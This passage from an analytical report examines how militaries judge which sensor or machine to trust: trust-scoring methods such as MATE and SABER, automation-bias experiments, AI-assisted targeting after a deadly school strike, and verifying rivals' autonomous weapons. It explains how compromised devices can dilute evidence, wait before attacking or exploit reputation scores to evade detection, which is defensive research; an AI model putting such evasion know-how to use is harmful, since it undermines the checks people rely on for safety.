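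Hallyburton and Pajic also write that MATE detects compromised devices with "near 90% accuracy". This figure measures how close the trust scores came to the ideal of 1 for a sound device and 0 for a compromised one, not the share of compromised devices caught. In the 94 per cent case, accuracy averaged 92 per cent for tracks and 87 per cent for devices, so the device scores were about 0.13 from the ideal on average.

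### How true reports can hide a false one

MATE combines all of a device's reports into one score, which an attacker could exploit. A device that starts at Beta(1, 1), correctly reports 99 objects and conceals a missile would score 100 ÷ 102, or 0.98. If contradictions count ninefold, it would score 100 ÷ 110, or 0.91, and a commander would probably still consider it reliable.

Watching the device for longer does not help. If it repeats the same 100 reports ten times, its 990 confirmations and ten contradictions give a score of 0.99, or 0.92 if contradictions are weighted ninefold. A much heavier penalty would expose it, but would equally lower the score of a sound device that makes random errors in 1 per cent of its reports, because a single score does not show whether the errors were scattered or all concerned the same missile.

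Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, call this problem evidence dilution. They tested heavier penalties in cases where one car reported a single object that did not exist. MATE flagged 11 per cent of the compromised cars at its normal setting and 36 per cent when the penalty was quadrupled, but the share of sound cars wrongly flagged also rose, from 10 to 32 per cent.

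### A separate score for each object

Liu and colleagues' remedy is called SABER. (It is unrelated to the programme of the same name at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.) SABER keeps MATE's general score and adds a closer examination of particular objects:

1. **Screening.** For each pair of a device and a nearby object, SABER keeps a running total that rises with each contradiction, falls with each agreement and never drops below zero. If sound devices contradict the others 5 per cent of the time and the designers want to detect a rate of 50 per cent, a contradiction adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or 2.3, and an agreement subtracts 0.6. With an alarm level of 6, three contradictions in a row trigger an examination, while four agreements wipe out a single contradiction.
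2. **An outside reference.** SABER estimates from the other devices' reports how likely the object is to exist, a number q. It excludes the examined device's present and past reports, so the device cannot support its own claim.
3. **A separate Beta score for the pair.** The value v is q if the device reports the object and 1 − q if it omits it. SABER weights this evidence by |2q − 1|, which is zero when the other devices are evenly divided, and multiplies it by a fixed factor. It also adds recent contradictions stored during screening.
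4. **A cap.** The device's overall trust cannot exceed its lowest score for any object under examination. SABER lifts the cap once the device has agreed with the others about that object for long enough.

If the device's score for the missile starts from Beta(1, 1), ten full contradictions lower it to 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08. The cap then lowers the device's overall trust from 0.99 to 0.08, however many other objects it reports correctly. SABER instead starts each pair from the device's general score, so the size of the drop depends on how much weight the designers give that score.

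Liu and colleagues tested SABER on OPV2V, a public set of simulated driving scenes, using groups of three to five cars. They prepared 688 cases in which one car either hid real objects or added false ones. That car behaved normally for ten frames (successive snapshots of the scene) and then attacked for ten. The cars shared finished lists of objects in some tests and data from an earlier stage of their neural networks in others.

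They compared SABER with MATE and two other defences. ROBOSAC looks for a group of cars whose combined detections agree with the receiving car's own, and LUCIA scores how far each car's neural-network data differ from the rest. The table shows results for attacks on a single object, using the stronger attack common to both kinds of test when the cars shared network data. The first figure in each cell is the share of compromised cars that the method flagged, and the second is the share of sound cars it wrongly flagged.

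| Attack | MATE | SABER | ROBOSAC | LUCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed object, shared lists | 97% / 15% | 90% / 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Invented object, shared lists | 11% / 10% | 100% / 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Concealed object, shared network data | 95% / 26% | 86% / 1% | 4% / 4% | 30% / 28% |
| Invented object, shared network data | 34% / 21% | 88% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 27% / 27% |

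MATE caught slightly more cars that concealed an object, but it also made many more false accusations. It did poorly against invented objects, because a false track has no history to contradict it and, under MATE, the attacker's own reports help to make it credible. If one compromised and one sound car are picked at random from the tests with shared lists, MATE gives the compromised one the lower score only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 96 per cent for SABER.

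LUCIA did better than SABER against an attack that altered the network data for the whole scene, flagging 91 per cent of compromised cars compared with SABER's 86 per cent. Against a weaker attack, SABER flagged only about half, partly because many of those attacks failed to change the report. Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, with fixed thresholds, so different settings might have narrowed the gap between those methods and SABER.

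Even SABER's low rate of false accusations matters in a large force. If one device in 100 is compromised and SABER performs as it did against concealed objects in shared lists, it would probably catch that device but also flag three or four of the 99 uncompromised ones. Only about one flag in five would then be correct, compared with about one in sixteen for MATE.

### From road traffic to the strait

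Both methods assume that the aggregator can be trusted. An opponent who controlled the ship's fusion computer could set every score at will, and the devices' good behaviour would not reveal the tampering.

They also need several devices with overlapping views. Cars at a junction often have such views, but the captain's radar and drone may be the only two devices covering a particular stretch of sea. If they have similar records and disagree, SABER has no third report to decide between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when one sound device contradicts one compromised device, it can remain unclear which is right. SABER also assumes only one attacker. MATE coped with two out of four in its tests, but Hallyburton and Pajic warn that devices which coordinate their false reports are harder to detect.

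Neither team tested military sensors. MATE predicts what a device should see using lidar, which shows where a wall blocks the view. A drone's camera may have a clear line of sight to a missile twenty kilometres away and still not show it, because the missile is too small in the picture. Software that treated the missing missile as a contradiction would penalise a working camera. A military version would have to estimate how likely each type of sensor was to detect each type of object at a given distance and in given weather.

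Time may be an even greater obstacle. When one car added a fake object to a shared list, SABER detected 1 per cent of the attackers after five frames, 27 per cent after seven and all of them after ten. A radar that sweeps the sea once every four seconds would need 40 seconds to provide ten observations, and the captain has only 40 seconds. Liu and colleagues say that attacks of one or two frames may end before SABER responds, and that an attacker who keeps switching between objects leaves too little evidence about each one.

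### A device that behaves well until the crisis

The attacks in these tests began soon after the scoring did, about two seconds into MATE's cases and after ten frames in SABER's main tests. An opponent who had tampered with a drone before a crisis could let it report accurately for months. Its accurate record would then make its first false report more likely to be trusted.

The drift in MATE's first step limits this protection. Suppose a drone receives one full confirmation per round for 1,000 rounds and then ten full contradictions. The table compares its scores with no drift and with ω = 0.05.

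| | Before the contradictions | After ten contradictions | After ten, weighted ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Drift of 5% per round | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

With drift, 1,000 rounds of good behaviour count about as much as 20, so the drone's score falls much faster. But the software also gives bad behaviour less weight over time. If the drone in the bottom right-hand cell stops reporting for 100 rounds, its score climbs back from 0.15 to 0.43, although nobody has repaired it. Designers can prevent this by requiring an inspection before a flagged device regains any trust.

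Even fast forgetting works only if other devices contradict the false report. If the drone is the only device that can see the missile, its score stays high.

### When the only correct device disagrees

A device's trust score can also fall when it is the only one that is right. Suppose five drones watch the same stretch of sea, each with a trust score of 0.9. False satellite-navigation signals have moved four of them out of position, so their cameras point at empty water. The fifth navigates by other means and correctly reports a missile.

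Under MATE, the missile's track starts at Beta(1, 1). The fifth drone's report adds 0.9 to α, and the other four drones' failure to report the missile adds 3.6 to β, which gives the track a trust of 0.29. The fifth drone then receives a value of 0.29 for reporting the missile, and the other four each receive 0.71 for missing it. The correct drone loses trust while the four mistaken drones tend to keep theirs, so the mistaken drones have more influence in the next round.

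SABER would probably penalise the correct drone more heavily. It would exclude that drone from the reference, which removes the only accurate evidence, and after repeated disagreement the cap would cut the drone's overall trust. SABER depends on this exclusion to detect false reports, so dropping it is not a solution. When Liu and colleagues let cars contribute to their own reference, at the same threshold, SABER detected only 6 per cent of the cars that concealed an object and none of those that invented one.

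*Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulation, in which 500 drones had to decide whether a target was present. In one test, a third of the drones were compromised. When those drones reversed 30 per cent of their reports, a method based on Beta reputations was right almost every time. When they reversed 80 per cent, its accuracy fell within about two rounds to 0.2 per cent, far worse than guessing. The method scored each drone against the group's decision, so once the majority was wrong, it raised the scores of the drones that were wrong and lowered the scores of the others.

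The uncompromised drones in this simulation spread false reports by copying their neighbours. They copied so heavily that half of them misreported even when no drone was compromised. Ren and colleagues say that other ways of reaching agreement need not have this defect, so the result shows how a reputation system can fail but gives little idea how often a real one would. Their own method stayed above 99 per cent accuracy by predicting how false reports would spread. It requires rough estimates of how many drones are compromised and how often they give false reports. They tested it only with estimates within 20 per cent of the truth, and a commander in a crisis would have no such estimates.

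An opponent might also exploit the scores. It could interfere with the navigation of a force's best drone for an hour, making the drone's reports contradict all the others and lowering its score sharply. The force's software would then discount that drone's reports when the real attack came, even though its navigation had recovered.

### Tests with known answers

A force can test a device with a task whose answer it already knows, rather than relying only on comparisons between devices. In *DASH* (2025), Wan, Yoon and colleagues, some of them from the US Army Research Laboratory, simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI system and a human analyst. When a member's trust score fell below 0.3, the command centre gave it a "bait task". A robot might have to photograph an object that the command centre had placed. If the robot failed, the command centre wiped and reinstalled the robot's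 software.

At the highest rate of attack, the team completed about 70 per cent of its missions, though the paper's summaries give figures from 60 to 80 per cent. A team without trust scores or defences completed fewer than 10 per cent. In the tests where team members were easiest to compromise, adding bait tasks to the other defences raised the success rate from about 60 per cent to above 80 per cent.

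The captain could use this idea on the five drones by telling each one to photograph the allied ship, whose position the radar has confirmed. Only the fifth drone would capture it, because the other four have false positions. The test would reveal the fault those four share, which comparing the drones' reports could not do.

A test with a known answer is less useful against a device that an opponent has altered to conceal only missiles, because the device would still photograph the ship correctly. DASH resets a member's trust to 1 after it passes a single bait task, so such a test could restore full confidence in a compromised drone. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that compromised drones may behave normally for a time to escape detection. It proposes mixing small test tasks with real ones and combining assessments from several drones. To test directly for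 concealed missiles, a force would have to show its drones a convincing imitation of one. If the imitation reached the live display, it could cause a false alarm like the one at NORAD in 1979.

### What military and drone trials have covered

The trials of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about whether trust scores would work in a real force. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) reports that a Beta reputation system identified about 80 per cent of malicious drones in a simulated swarm. But the system scored drones on how they handled messages, such as whether they blocked other drones' data. A drone that passed on every message promptly but reported false sightings could have kept a high score.

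Armed forces have flown real swarms, but for other purposes. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gave the British Army a swarm of eight drones, and soldiers experimented with it for eight weeks to learn how far swarms could help with tasks such as reconnaissance. In May 2026, nearly 1,000 people took part in Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania with jamming and sometimes tens of drones at once, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). Soldiers practised attacking with massed drones and defending against them. Neither account describes a test of whether a swarm could detect a compromised member.

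*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), from the German armed forces' university in Munich and two Italian universities, describes a design that handles conflicting reports without tracking each device's reputation. In its simulation, two drones and a ground vehicle defend a coast against a hostile drone. The software sends them out only if radar and radio detections agree, a camera confirms the target within three seconds and a person authorises a response to that target. In 60 test runs with conflicting, late or unauthorised evidence, the software never launched a mission.

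Borghoff and colleagues also gave each vehicle a separate runtime monitor. The monitor prevented every collision that a forged mission or a compromised controller would have caused, but only when an independent gate enforced its decisions. It prevented none when the compromised controller was responsible for enforcing them. A force that relies on trust scores would have the same problem if it left a suspect drone to enforce its own restrictions.

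This design avoids acting on a disputed report, but it can confirm a threat only within the camera's view. If the radar correctly detects a target outside that view, the vehicles stay where they are. That may be acceptable when the target is a slow drone and there is time to move a camera, but the captain in the strait might lose the ship while waiting for a second sensor to confirm the threat.

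## How do operators and their organisations decide which machine to believe?

Trust scores and sensor votes are only advice, which the captain in the strait must still accept or reject. Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine that is wrong, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject one that is right. The captain's organisation affects both errors, because it decides what the display shows, how the crew trains and who may order a second look.

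### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep their answer or switch. The advice was wrong about half the time.

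Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

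These figures measure reliance on advice, so a participant who switched to the right answer counts the same as one whom the AI misled. Taking advice was often sensible, because participants had got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing. The upper end of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

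For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
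|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That reading is doubtful because the cadets' percentages are shares of 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The 44 per cent therefore probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

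Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the label was no guide to their accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' response a sign of well-calibrated trust. In a real force, relying on such a label helps only if the people who write it have done the testing.

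The cadets' advantage may not come from their training. They were better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice compared with 52 per cent for the public. However, the difference between the groups when the advice was misleading remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common. Cadets are not experienced officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

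Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to a warship. Participants always gave their own answer before they received advice, whereas the captain sees the radar's missile symbol before forming a view. The test also could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

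### How false alarms make crews ignore a working detector

A detector can lose its crew's trust even when it meets its specification. When missiles are rare, the detector described earlier gives about ten false alarms for every real one. A crew that ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, and each false alarm they ignore will strengthen the habit.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students monitor a system while doing another task. An automated aid that gave false alarms harmed their performance more than one that missed problems. False alarms weakened both their response to alarms and their reliance on the aid when it was silent. Misses appeared to weaken only that reliance.

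Whether a crew should act on a doubtful alarm depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real, acting makes sense when missing a missile would be more than about ten times worse than responding to nothing (0.91 ÷ 0.09 is about 10). Turning the drone's camera takes almost no effort, so the crew should do it for every alarm. Firing might kill an airliner's passengers, so the crew would need a much higher chance that the alarm is real before firing. A force that gives weak alarms an easy, routine response can keep its crews from learning to ignore them.

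### Which aids improve decisions

Fusion software could show "60 per cent" beside a track instead of a plain symbol. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 tracks with that label are real. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested such figures in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). The figures helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate, probably because participants had little knowledge of their own to fall back on when the AI's confidence was low. A captain with a second sensor is better placed, because it provides other evidence about a doubtful track.

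Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The research they review favours designs that make users check the machine's output.

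One way to reduce over-reliance on an AI is to ask users to decide before they see its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A navy that chose its displays by operator preference might therefore reject the most helpful ones.

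The best evidence on displaying conflicting data comes from real events. During the 1980 false alarms, duty officers became suspicious because the same screens showed hundreds of missiles and blank sensor readings. Modern fusion software tends to remove such contradictions because it is designed to produce one picture. A display could show the missile detected by the radar beside the camera's view of empty sea, but the captain would still have to resolve the conflict within forty seconds.

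Crews have little reason to check a machine they have never seen fail, and training with deliberate faults can give them one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced rare failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the risk of following bad advice. The experiment was small, but it measured what people did and not just how confident they felt.

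### Authority in Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can both fire at a missile faster than a crew could, but the two services gave their crews different kinds of authority over automatic firing.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how Navy captains decide in advance what the Aegis system may do. The captain approves "doctrine statements", rules that specify which kinds of track the system may engage and under what conditions. The crew can switch these rules on and off as the situation changes. The system has several levels of automation, and only the highest lets it fire without a further human decision. A separate switch blocks firing altogether.

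Patriot crews in 2003 had less of this control in practice. According to Horowitz and Kahn, their established routine was to default to the automated settings. The difference is partly because a cruiser's captain has many years of experience and answers for the whole ship, whereas a much more junior officer may control a Patriot battery's fire. The Army also expected missile barrages that would leave little time for individual decisions.

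The Navy's arrangement protects mainly against a machine that fires too readily. It did not prevent the shootdowns by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, both Aegis ships, because in each case people decided to fire. Captains need careful rules for the crew as well as the machine, such as which sources the crew must compare before the captain gives the order to fire.

### How a guess becomes a finding

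Crews at least watch the same devices every day, but a commander who receives a written report may know nothing about the machine that helped produce it. This happened when a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo reached the US military as a standard intelligence report.

Caveats can disappear through ordinary editing. Suppose an analyst's conclusion depends on three inferences: that a manifest belongs to a particular ship, that a code in it refers to a certain material, and that the material is for weapons. If each inference has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If software then summarises the conclusion as "the ship is carrying weapons material", a reader cannot tell how uncertain it is.

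Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargame researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers always left out the uncertainty and the origin of their data. With AI, she says, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

US intelligence agencies have general rules, Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206, which tell analysts to express uncertainty and document their sources. But AI can produce text in the required form without anyone having checked the substance. There is still no common standard for verifying the output, perhaps partly because different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, as Hindustan Times reports.

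The Pentagon has stricter rules for AI-written software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A similar record could travel with an intelligence finding:

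| Record | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original sources and their dates | Whether several reports rest on one source, or on an outdated one |
| The model, its version and the question put to it | Whether a known fault applies, or the question suggested the answer |
| Which statements are inferences | Which step to check first |
| A likelihood in numbers | Whether the finding justifies a dangerous action |
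| Who compared the finding with its sources, and when | Whether anyone did |

Software could sign this record together with the finding, so that nobody could later remove a caveat without invalidating the signature. Some readers may lack clearance for the original sources, so the record could name an office that has access and can answer questions. The record would also need to be short, because a commander with ten minutes will not read a long one.

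### US rules in late 2026

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is still the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Reviewers must check that a weapon's design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to NDTV. The wording does not set a minimum time for a decision or require a person to approve every shot.

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. The same order calls for governance policies for AI in national security systems and a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, either of which could include a common standard for checking AI-written intelligence. Congress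 may add its own requirements. A Senate panel has approved a set, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

Other policies push for faster adoption. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", Hindustan Times reports. The targeting doctrine revised in April is more cautious. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, according to NDTV. But it also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

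A memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how approval rules can favour speed. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and send a central task force a written justification if they deny a request to use such a weapon. The announcement mentions no similar requirement for approvals, so an official whose doubts lead to a denial faces extra paperwork.

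The services also may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids duplicate work, but the interaction problem can arise when a new machine starts operating beside an unchanged weapon. It is unclear whether officials would count the new machine's arrival as a material change.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to be cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. DOT&E reported on the 2013 IFF exercise. Such exercises can expose faults between systems that each maker's own tests would miss, but only if staff have time to plan them and analyse the results.

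### What changed after Minab

Press accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation now give more detail about how outdated data led to the strike on the school. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Officials also said the pace of the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, had left less time for checks.

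Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. Maven gave no warning, and there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. If these accounts are right, the staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the data had been checked. This was an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

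The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

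Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a person must do that after each flag. The 1980s database depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Until the military links them, another analyst's note could go unread in the same way.

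The false-alarm problem could also affect the new flags. Suppose two of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites, and the software flags 90 per cent of civilian sites but also 5 per cent of military targets. It would produce about 52 flags, of which only two would be correct. Reviewers who had dismissed thirty false flags in a row might dismiss the next one too quickly. But checking all 52 at half an hour each would take 26 hours of work, which a small team could do properly in a day. The Pentagon has not published how often the real flags are right.

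It is less clear who can insist on a check. Target vetting, which examines the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder. Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone had started formal vetting for the school. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers who looked over targets in the last day or two could ask for computer analysis of satellite images if they noticed something odd. Without older images to compare with the new ones, they had little reason to ask.

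*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A compulsory pause for the whole force would be hard to accept during a war, and an enemy might exploit it. A narrower rule could suspend only the suspect data source or device. Any analyst or operator could mark it as unconfirmed, but only a named officer could restore it, after an inspection. With this rule, the Gettysburg's operators could have marked the faulty identification equipment before the watch changed, and the next crew would have seen the warning.

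### Israel's use of Lavender

Israel's experience in Gaza shows that a formal human check can achieve little. The Israeli magazine +972, as summarised by Keating, reported that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 wrongly identified people.

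The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a strike were probably incorrect. In their view, the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, retraining the operators would have changed little, because commanders had already decided how many errors to tolerate.

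That distinction also applies to the United States. Kahn and colleagues argue that if staff trust software more than its accuracy justifies because they are following a procedure, the fault lies with the organisation, not with the operator's psychology. The American changes after Minab concentrate on better data and automatic warnings. They do not show how much doubt a US commander may accept, and because the new doctrine is not public, outsiders cannot compare it with Israel's.

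### Speed and checks

Commanders have good reasons to want AI. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts (Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). An Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

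Faster analysis can also prevent mistakes. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school in Minab, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed it. The revised doctrine also expects AI to confirm that data is accurate by comparing several sources, though this would help only where the sources are independent.

Critics doubt that speed has delivered what its supporters promised. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Defense One (2026) concludes from Minab that Maven can move targets through the process faster than people can validate each step. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said a human always makes the final decision. But US forces made 5,500 strikes in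 the first 11 days, or 500 a day, and a final human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to check the evidence behind what the display shows.

In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation of early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. Still, the military's claim that AI makes targeting more precise needs better evidence than the number of targets hit.

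Speed matters much more for a mobile launcher that may leave within minutes than for a building. The school was on land that planners had probably listed as a military site long before the war. A half-hour check of each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people, and they could have done it weeks earlier.

The captain has no time for such a review when a missile is approaching the ship. The navy has to do it before the ship sails, by testing the radar and camera together, practising with faults in each, and setting rules for which responses a single sensor may trigger. The captain can then use the forty seconds to check whether the situation fits the conditions those rules were written for.

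## What can rival states verify about each other's machines?

The captain's navy can test its own radar and camera before the ship sails, but it cannot test the rival's patrol vessel. It does not know whether that vessel's weapons will respond to a guidance radar or a drone overhead, and the rival has good reasons to keep this secret. Cold War navies had a similar problem with each other's crews, and they reduced it with confidence-building measures. These are steps short of arms control that make military behaviour more predictable, such as advance notices, hotlines and rules of conduct. They work best when each side can check what the other is doing, which is much harder when the behaviour depends on software.

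### Why reading the code is not enough

Arms control treaties have usually relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

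Suppose the rival lets inspectors read the patrol vessel's software in port, and they confirm that it never fires first. Technicians could install a different version that evening, and outsiders would see no change. A potential enemy would also have learned from the inspection how close a ship can come before the vessel fires and which decoys would fool its sensors. Even a state with peaceful intentions has reason to refuse an inspection, so a refusal is poor evidence of bad faith.

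A force can check its own drones through attestation, in which each drone sends signed evidence of the software it is running. This would not work for a rival's drones. The rival would make the chips and hold the keys, so the force would have to trust the party it was trying to check.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that as military strength comes to depend on software, governments may find it harder to judge how strong a rival is and may miscalculate. They add that the opposite could happen if AI makes intelligence services much better at measuring foreign forces.

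### Proving a property without showing the program

Cryptography offers a partial answer called a zero-knowledge proof. It convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. For the patrol vessel, it could work like this:

1. The rival's navy computes a hash of its program together with a secret random number, and publishes the hash. It can't then substitute another program without a mismatch.
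2. Both sides agree on a property in mathematical terms, for example that the program never orders fire on the report of a single sensor.
3. The rival's engineers prove that the hashed program has this property. They then turn their proof into a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the program.
4. The captain's navy checks the zero-knowledge proof against the published hash. It learns that the property holds, but not how the program works.

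Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how, in principle, to prove something about a program without disclosing it, although the computation can be very slow for large programs. The harder problem is proving to the captain that the rival's ship is running that program, because its crew could run a second program or connect the weapons to a manual switch. Such a proof would require hardware aboard that both navies trust. The captain's navy would suspect a chip made by the rival, and the rival would suspect that a foreign chip was reporting its ship's position. No existing scheme lets a state prove to a distrustful rival that a warship at sea is running a particular program.

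The two sides could instead agree to demonstrations, in which the rival's machine responds to test scenarios that the captain's navy chooses. Three hundred random tests would probably expose a machine that wrongly fires in 1 per cent of scenarios. The same tests would have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of exposing a machine that wrongly fires only after a secret trigger found in one scenario in a million. The demonstrations would also help the captain's navy learn how to provoke the machine or hide from it.

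### What a rival can observe

Navies cannot inspect each other's software at sea, so in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, separates facts about uncrewed vehicles that a rival could probably verify from facts it could not. He advises governments to write rules only about the first kind. If a rule covers something nobody can check, he argues, each side will suspect the other of breaking it. The table uses his division.

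| Question about an uncrewed vehicle | Can a rival check? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it, and how is it moving? | Yes, once detected | Radar and cameras |
| How does it behave in routine encounters? | Yes | Records of past encounters |
| What lights and markings does it show? | Yes | By looking |
| What does it broadcast? | Yes | Comparison with other sensors |
| Is it armed, and with what? | Sometimes | Only some weapons are visible |
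| How many are in the area? | Usually not | Many are small or hard to detect |
| Is it autonomous or remotely piloted? | No | The difference is mostly in software |
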